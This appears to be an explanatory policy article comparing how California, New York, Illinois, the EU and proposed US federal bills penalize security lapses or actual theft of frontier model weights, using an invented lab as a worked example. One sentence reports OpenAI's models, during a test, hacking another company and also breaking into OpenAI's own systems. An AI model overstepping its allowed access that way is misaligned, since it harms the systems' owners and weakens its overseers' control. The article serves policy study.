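# Enforcing cybersecurity at frontier AI labs: fines for security lapses or penalties for actual compromise

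## What AI labs have to protect, and when a penalty can apply

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and laws usually identify such companies by computing power, revenue or spending. They hold files that criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to copy, and lawmakers have started to require security measures for those files. Any such rule must specify what triggers a penalty. A legislature can penalize a lapse, which is a failure to have or follow a required security measure, whether or not anyone exploits it. It can also wait until there is a compromise, meaning an actual break-in, theft or unauthorized change affecting the lab's models or systems. Which of these should trigger a penalty, or whether something between them should, depends a good deal on what a lab has to protect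 and from whom.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. For the largest models they fill terabytes of storage. Developers spend most of their money producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those figures are old for this field, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation, puts the investment behind today's strongest models in the billions of dollars. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the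 structure engineers choose before training. The architecture is much smaller than the weights, many more employees know it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the know-how for building the next model, which is harder to guard than a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also for RAND, found that such knowledge sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Security rules tend to start with weights partly because they are a single large object that a lab can keep in a few places and monitor.

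The lab loses less from a theft than one might expect, because it still has its own copy and its own customers. Other people carry much of the danger. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Nobody at the lab can do any of this to a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that many safeguards sit in the weights themselves or in layers closely tied to them, which puts them in the thief's hands along with everything else. The same agenda warns that a rival state with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. A lab that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to spend less on protection than outsiders would want, and this is the basic case for having a penalty at all. (Copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries and training another model on the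 answers is a different problem from breaking in.)

### Attackers, and the five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are ordinary hacking, while others involve bribery, tampered equipment, a planted employee or even an armed break-in. Nevo and colleagues then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available to them, and defined a security level for each class. SL1 could probably stop the weakest class, and SL5 could plausibly stop the strongest.

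| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough resources of that attacker | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
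| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware caps how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights not in live use sit on a completely isolated network |

Protection against insiders starts at SL3, although the RAND team considered them one of the biggest risks to a lab at SL2. Bribery is one reason. Against an average technology company with basic security, the experts gave a lone hacker at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding with a bribe, and a criminal group or insider 60 to 80 percent. States also have methods that criminals mostly lack, such as getting an agent hired by the target. The experts gave criminals at most a 20 percent chance of doing this, compared with 40 to 60 percent for a routine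 state operation and above 80 percent for a top-priority one.

Each level of the scale is defined by the attacker it should stop, and has a separate list of measures that the experts thought would roughly get a lab there. This matters for anyone writing the scale into law because an inspector can check the list, but a lab could take every listed measure and still fall short, and it is much harder to establish whether its system would hold against a foreign intelligence service. RAND offered the lists as guidance and stated that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

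The experts also agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures are already enough against everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 the RAND team judged SL5 unattainable and thought some of the necessary technology might take around five years to develop. The first revision of a dedicated standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

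### Where the labs stand in 2026

The best public evidence on the two leading labs is second-hand. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account ran in Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, could not independently verify the report. If the rating is right, the two companies can withstand conventional attacks but are still vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

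Neither company's reply, as reported by ProtoThema, contradicts the rating. Anthropic called for more investment against state-backed attackers and said that protecting the strongest models is a national security matter that needs government and industry to work together. OpenAI pointed to multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its protection against sophisticated insiders and states was a weak point, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

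Labs' own statements are hard to compare with RAND's levels because the labs define their own terms. Anthropic's safety framework, its published plan for managing severe risks, has treated "sophisticated" insiders as a separate category, which depends on who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Anthropic staff and outside critics have argued publicly over how many people at the company's business partners fit that definition. The same wording could cover a few dozen people or several thousand, which are very different security problems.

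### The record of compromises

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. However, Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case, and arguably two, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking permanently. Their examples were Meta's language model, which spread online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

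The incidents made public in 2026 also did not involve weight theft, though some came close to things a lab would want to keep private. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident, drawing on the company's August risk report. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic blocked this access within a day of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic also conceded that a hostile actor could probably have got a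 job at one of these vendors before April.

In late July, three researchers from a security company called Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of some OpenAI users through the company's community forum, including those of OpenAI employees whose accounts connected to internal email. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw but could not exploit it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that same night, and the team got in the next day. The work took under three days. One of the three, Mohan Pedhapati, estimated that it would have taken him two to three months alone and without AI.

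The Hacktron case fits poorly with RAND's scale, which uses people, time and money as a rough guide to what an attacker can do. Three people working for three days rank near the bottom of that scale. The case suggests that a lab's security level can fall without any change in its defenses, because attackers have better tools. It does not show that a small team could steal a model, since these three were skilled professionals and got nowhere near the weights. Also in July, OpenAI's own models hacked another company during a test, and the agents got into OpenAI's systems as well.

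It is hard to judge how reassuring the absence of a confirmed theft is. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts who spoke to Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security. The public record would look roughly the same whether nobody had stolen any weights or a capable state had stolen them secretly.

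### From safeguard to harm

Harm from stolen model weights can follow a sequence of events: a lab lets a required safeguard lapse, someone breaks in, they take the weights, and somebody uses them to hurt people. A penalty can apply at several points in this sequence, and the example of an invented lab, Calder AI, shows how much the choice matters.

Suppose the law obliges Calder to keep its weights on restricted servers and to let staff reach them only through software that hinders copying. The statute might impose this duty directly, or it might oblige Calder to follow its own safety framework. In March a research team, frustrated by the slow interface, puts a second full copy of the weights on an ordinary computing cluster. This lapse is realistic, since the RAND experts gave state agencies a better than 80 percent chance of making progress through extra, less secure copies at a typical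 company. Nobody outside Calder has noticed the copy yet. Under a lapse-based penalty, a regulator who learns of it can fine Calder straight away, whether the information comes from an inspection, an employee or a simulated attack (an authorized attempt to break in).

In June a foreign intelligence service tricks a contractor into giving up a password and gets onto Calder's network. It finds the second copy and moves it out over several weeks. The following winter, criminals who have obtained the model remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's computers, harming patients.

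An outcome-based penalty could apply at the break-in in June, at the theft a few weeks later or at the harm in winter, depending on how the legislature wrote it. If the law counts only injury or damage, Calder owes nothing for about half a year after losing the weights, when it can no longer get them back and the public might most want to know about the theft. If the law counts any break-in, a team like Hacktron's, working with the lab's permission, could trigger a penalty unless the drafters make an exception.

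Under a fault standard, Calder pays an outcome-based penalty only if its safeguards were inadequate. Here they plainly were, since the stolen copy should never have existed. If the research team had followed the rules and the intruders had got in through a software flaw known only to their own agency, Calder would owe nothing. Under strict liability, where a company pays for a bad outcome however careful it was, Calder would owe as much as if it had been careless. A lab at SL3 facing a top-priority state operation could then have to pay for a breach that the best available defenses would not have prevented.

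Suppose instead that the second copy sat on the cluster all year and no intruder came. Calder ran the same risk as before, but only a lapse-based penalty could apply. The same is true if intruders stole the weights and nobody at Calder noticed. A regulator unaware of the theft could not impose an outcome-based penalty, but an inspector could still find the forbidden copy.

Under a fault standard, a legislature also has to decide whether any security lapse is enough for a penalty, or only one that contributed to the theft. The question looks easy in Calder's story because the second copy was both the lapse and the thieves' way out. A real lab will usually have several lapses at once, such as late software updates or overdue staff training, and most of them will have nothing to do with how a given thief got in. But if the lapse must have contributed to the theft, someone has to reconstruct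 an intrusion that a skilled attacker has tried to hide.

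## What the laws in force punish

If Calder AI operated in California, it could already face a fine for leaving a second copy of its weights on an ordinary cluster, but only if its published plan prohibited such copies. The theft in June would not increase the fine, and Calder would not have to report the theft to the state until someone was hurt.

Four jurisdictions have signed laws on how frontier developers protect their weights. Developers can already be fined under California's act and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's act begin a year later. All four laws penalize lapses and failures to report, but none sets a fine for the theft of weights. They differ mostly in who decides what counts as a lapse and how large the fines can be.

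### California lets the lab write the rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places most of its duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or moving its unreleased model weights without permission.

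The act sets no minimum for that protection. If Calder's framework commits it to keeping weights on restricted servers, the second copy is a violation. If the framework mentions only "appropriate access controls", Calder can argue that it broke no promise, although the weights are in the same danger. Calder can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

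Anthropic supported this approach. In a letter that appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for lawmakers, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier attempt. It added that several labs already published such frameworks, and that without a legal duty they might cut back on safety work to compete. A good argument for this approach is that attackers' tools change faster than statutes do, and a lab can update its own plan in a month. The drawback is that the most careful lab takes on the most legal risk, because it has made the most specific promises.

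The act does not define "unreleased", which may leave another gap. In the ordinary sense, weights are unreleased if nobody outside the company can download them, even if customers use the model. But a lab could argue that the word covers only models that have not yet gone on sale. On that reading, the framework would not have to cover the weights of the lab's main commercial products.

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for four kinds of failure:

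- It did not publish a required document or send it to the state.
- It did not report a critical safety incident.
- It made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
- It did not comply with its framework.

Penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. The act does not require that the company knew about the violation or that any harm followed, so the penalty is for the lapse itself. The act gives no method for counting violations. Calder's second copy sat on the cluster for about three months before the thieves found it, and a court could treat that as one violation or many.

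A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this before the bill passed, pointing out that small companies can build models as dangerous as those of large ones. The objection also applies to the theft of model weights, because a powerful model is just as useful to a thief when its owner is small.

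The attorney general also has to find out about a lapse. SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections or audits, so the most likely source is an employee. The act bars retaliation against staff who report violations to the attorney general, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researchers who made Calder's second copy probably would not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect them. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed them in the final amendments. Outsiders cannot easily check for lapses, because a company may redact parts of its framework to protect its cybersecurity. It must say what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

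### Why California hears about a theft only after an injury

SB 53 counts accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without permission as a critical safety incident only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Calder would therefore have nothing to report in June. The duty would arise only after the hospital attack in winter, and Calder would have 15 days from discovering the incident, which would require learning that the attackers had used its model. If it never learned this, it would never have to report.

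A separate rule requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For stolen weights, this warning comes too late to protect the first victim, because a theft counts as a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone.

A theft that injures no one becomes reportable only if it leads to harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. If thieves set Calder's model loose and it carried out a cyberattack on that scale with no meaningful human supervision, Calder would have to report it. The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that counts any property damage resulting from a theft, but that definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not add to what a company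 must report.

The injury condition was added late. The same Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), examined a version of the bill in which any unauthorized access to a large developer's weights was a critical safety incident, as was any copying or modification, even if nobody was hurt. By September, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The committee's September analysis lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns but does not explain it further.

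Under the earlier wording, "unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening a file without the right approval, and a state office that received a report on each such event would have trouble spotting the serious ones. But legislators could have dealt with this by requiring a report only when an incident clearly increased the risk of serious harm, a test that bills in California and New York had already used. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, criticized the final wording, arguing that a theft of weights "should be a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities because the injuries come afterward.

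The history of the $1 million cap is less simple than it looks. The committee reported that legislators had reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, and this is true, but the higher figure had never applied to most violations. The July amendments sorted violations by what the company knew and how much danger it created:

| Violation | July 2025 maximum | Final maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
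| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million the first time, then $10 million | $1 million |

Only a company that knowingly and repeatedly created serious danger gained from the change. Every first offense now has a cap at least as high as before. If Calder's management did not know about the second copy and it created a material risk, the July version would have limited the fine to $100,000, while the final act allows $1 million. Severity still affects the amount, so a court should not fine a company as much for a late document as for a reckless lapse. The trade groups complained that the act allowed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The final act had dropped the July version's 30-day period along with its tiers.

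Legislators also dropped independent audits, which the July amendments would have required every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own plan and listed the places where the plan was too unclear to tell. That list could have exposed vague promises, which are the easiest way around the law as enacted.

### SB 1047 put its largest fines on harm

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a security standard directly. According to Acheson, Chou and Epstein, in *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval*, a developer would have needed reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access before it started training a covered model. This duty would have applied however modest the developer's own plan was.

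The bill also covered thefts that injured no one. It counted the theft or escape of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. The developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident to the attorney general.

According to the Assembly committee, the bill's largest penalties applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft of property, or that created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The bill generally covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the cap for a first violation would have started at around $10 million. If Calder had spent $1 billion on computing power to train its model, it could have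 faced a fine of $100 million after the hospital attack.

Calder's liability in June is less clear. The attorney general could have argued that a foreign intelligence service's possession of a powerful model was itself an imminent risk to public safety. Calder would have answered that the spies had not yet used the model against anyone. Much of the bill's force at the moment of theft would have depended on that dispute, although the attorney general could also have asked a court to order the company to fix its security.

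Newsom did not object to these penalties in the passages of his veto message included in the committee's analysis. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and lacked a basis in evidence about what AI systems can do. He also wrote that consequences for bad actors should be severe. SB 53, which he signed the following year, kept the focus on large models and reduced the consequences. The law makes it much easier to penalize a lapse that harms nobody, as long as the lapse breaks a promise. But a company that carelessly loses its model weights and contributes to a disaster faces the same cap of $1 million per violation.

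### New York moved toward California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with much larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), and she and the legislature settled on $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

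Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. She signed the amendment that lowered the fines on March 27, 2026. The amendment's other main change replaced a test based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

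The final version of New York's act requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a safety framework (Davis Polk, 2026), so a developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined there too. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final text does not require third-party audits. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers will help to pay for. The attorney general enforces the act, which bars private lawsuits.

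New York's 2025 bill differed most from California's law, SB 53, in how it treated a theft that injured no one. The bill required a report if an incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and Tsalidis praised New York for closing the gap that California had left open. Legislators have since rewritten the act to bring it closer to SB 53, so her comparison is no longer a reliable guide to what a lab must report from January.

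### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. It has the same revenue and computing thresholds and the same duty to have a framework for unreleased weights. As under SB 53, companies have to report a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury. The maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue.

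The reporting deadline is stricter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. But Calder's 72 hours would still not start until the hospital attack.

Illinois's law adds an audit requirement, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see the parts of the framework that the company has hidden from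 the public, although the company can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.

In Illinois, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Failing to hire an auditor is a violation, and a deviation the auditor finds may be one too. These reports give the Illinois attorney general a regular source of information that California's attorney general lacks.

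A yearly audit could easily miss a copy of the weights like Calder's, which thieves found within three months. The company may also remove cybersecurity details from the version of the audit report it sends to the attorney general, and those could be the findings that matter for weight security. Under the act, auditors check whether a company has followed its framework. They aren't instructed to point out vague passages, as they were in California's abandoned draft, so an auditor could find Calder fully compliant with a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

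Under the Illinois act's safe harbor, a developer can choose to comply with a federal standard instead, if the state agency has approved that standard and it includes incident reporting and independent audits. Breaking the standard then counts as a violation of the act. California has a similar option, but only for incident reporting.

### The EU judges the protection itself

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for the physical infrastructure that supports them. A model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

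Unlike in California, a lab's own plan does not settle whether it has complied. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could decide that Calder's security was inadequate even if Calder had kept every promise it made. It could also find a lab's security adequate despite a minor departure from its plan. The duty applies before any theft, and after one it works like a fault standard, since a lab with adequate protection would not be in breach merely because a very capable state robbed it.

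Nobody can say very precisely what "adequate" means. The best guide is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other companies must do so by other means.

Under the code's security commitment, each signatory sets a security goal that names the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. It must then take suitable measures to meet that goal. An appendix lists such measures, including a secure internal register of every device and location that holds model weights. Calder's unregistered second copy would plainly fall short on this point, unless Calder could show that it achieved the same protection another way.

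The attackers named in the code roughly match those at RAND's SL3, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The code covers state agencies only through a general reference to other attackers the company should expect. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so they may be close to complying if the AI Office expects protection against criminals and insiders. If it expects protection against capable states, they probably fall well short, as does every other lab.

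The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the copying of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. It allows ten days to report a death. The act's definition of a serious incident centers on harm to people, property, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, so a company that has not signed the code might argue that it need not report a theft until harm follows. Calder would have had to tell the AI Office in June if it had signed the code and noticed the theft.

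The EU's fines can be much larger than California's. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. With €10 billion in turnover, Calder could be fined up to €300 million. A single violation in California could cost it $1 million, or about 0.01 percent of its turnover.

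To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission also considers the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments under the code. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly, including through independent experts. Article 93 lets it require safety measures or, in extreme cases, the withdrawal of a model from the market. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a company that ignores a request, gives inaccurate answers or refuses access to its model risks a fine even if its security is sound. These powers partly make up for the lack of routine audits, because the office can demand information without waiting for a leak or a whistleblower.

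These powers have existed only since August 2, 2026. The obligations began a year earlier, and in that year the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss problems with a provider. The office has described these dialogues as its preferred first tool and expects to hold more of them now that it can impose fines. It will use its formal powers if the dialogues fail. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. In an analysis for Lawfare that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School expects the office's early choices, including how differently it treats companies that signed the code, to affect how seriously companies take the rules.

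California's record will be harder for outsiders to judge. From January 1, 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with anonymized and combined figures. Even a complete report would omit thefts that had not yet injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage.

### The laws compared

| Law | Security duty | What triggers a penalty | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Weights stolen, nobody hurt |
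|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | Breaking the framework, missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | No report required, barring catastrophic property damage |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Reasonable protections before training begins | Largest fines for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk to public safety | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Attorney general | Report within 72 hours if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rose |
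| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a framework | Breaking the act's framework or reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Reportable in the 2025 bill if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rose; legislators have since amended the act |
| Illinois act (framework and audits from January 2028) | Same as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as SB 53, plus failure to get an audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | Same as SB 53 |
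| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Intentional or negligent breach, or refusing information, access or required measures | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the AI Office | Signatories to the code report within five days; the duty is less clear for others |

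## What the bills before the US Congress would punish

Under the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, Calder AI would have to report the theft of its weights within 72 hours of learning about it, even if nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone. Each day that the second copy sat on the ordinary cluster could also cost the company up to $1 million.

Congress has not passed any bill on how frontier developers secure their models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not include a power to block models. Two narrower bills and a draft from Anthropic also address security or stopping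 a model.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) and four others | Introduced July 23 and sent to committee; Trahan outlined a revision in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Introduced July 23; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
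| American AI Security Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D) and Mike Lawler (R) | Introduced November 10 and sent to committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None announced | Shared privately with members of Congress, then leaked |

### The FRONTIER Act's daily fines

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support it, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research organization.

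As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, much as California does. A company is large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would cover a lab with few customers and a large training budget, which California's revenue threshold misses. The framework would have to explain how the company protects its "nonpublic" weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. That term is clearer than California's "unreleased" because weights that run behind a commercial service are not public.

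Calder's second copy would still be a violation only if Calder's own framework prohibited it. However, the bill also requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including on weight security, within 180 days, which would leave labs less room for vague promises. The fines, though, apply to violations of the bill's section on transparency and reporting, which never mentions the minimum requirements. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* treats them as part of the duty, but a lab with a weak framework could argue otherwise in court.

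The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate one. If Calder's copy broke its framework for the three months before the intruders found it, Calder could owe about $90 million, compared with $1 million if a California court treated the whole period as one violation. An independent auditor would check compliance every year. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

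The bill treats accessing, changing or taking weights without authorization as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have 24 hours to alert law enforcement. These duties apply to every company that has passed the computing threshold, however small. Unlike in California, the fines for ignoring them do too.

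Calder would owe no fine for the theft of its weights if it had followed its framework and reported on time. The broad definition could also produce many trivial reports, as the early version of California's bill might have.

### A failed assessment without a fine

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's framework and practices are adequate. The bill defines adequate as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore criticize Calder's security even if Calder had kept every promise in its framework.

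After a critical report, Calder would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough. Calder could be liable for up to $1 million a day if it refused to hire a verifier, withheld access or skipped a step in this exchange. But the bill sets no fine for leaving security at a level the verifier has judged inadequate. The pressure to improve it would come from the summary Calder must publish and the possibility of an emergency order.

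Under such an order, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could make the order depend on specific security measures, for example by telling Calder to stop running its model until it had deleted the extra copy. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who willfully defied it could go to prison. To count as an imminent catastrophic risk, the danger must be present or impending, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A forbidden copy that nobody had found would rarely meet this threshold. After a theft, an order could stop Calder from using its own model but could not stop the thieves from using their copy.

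In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs independent verification, praised the bill for relying on verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold them accountable mainly through their licenses. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue a verifier, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits except over willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

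Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft protected whistleblowers against retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The July bill does let members of the public report critical safety incidents to Commerce confidentially, so a Calder engineer could report the June theft that way. But the second copy in March was a lapse and not yet an incident, and nothing in the bill would stop Calder from firing an engineer who complained about it.

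### What Trahan's revision would change

The July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office aimed this clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The clause might still let a state directly require labs to secure their weights, since that duty does not clearly fall under any of these areas.

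On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws and keep those that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's text had not appeared a week later. If the revision keeps July's definition of an incident, its reporting rule on stolen weights would presumably replace California's and Illinois's, which require a report only after someone has died or been injured.

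Other reported changes are harder to interpret. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, lists a new Office of AI Security, broader incident reporting and civil penalties for near misses. A fine for a near miss could be a new kind of penalty in this field, because a company would pay for an event that almost caused harm, even if it had followed its framework. But the penalties might apply only to companies that hide near misses they are required to report, which would be a much smaller change.

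Hashim and colleagues consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards. This suggests that most of what counts as a security lapse would still depend on the lab's own framework.

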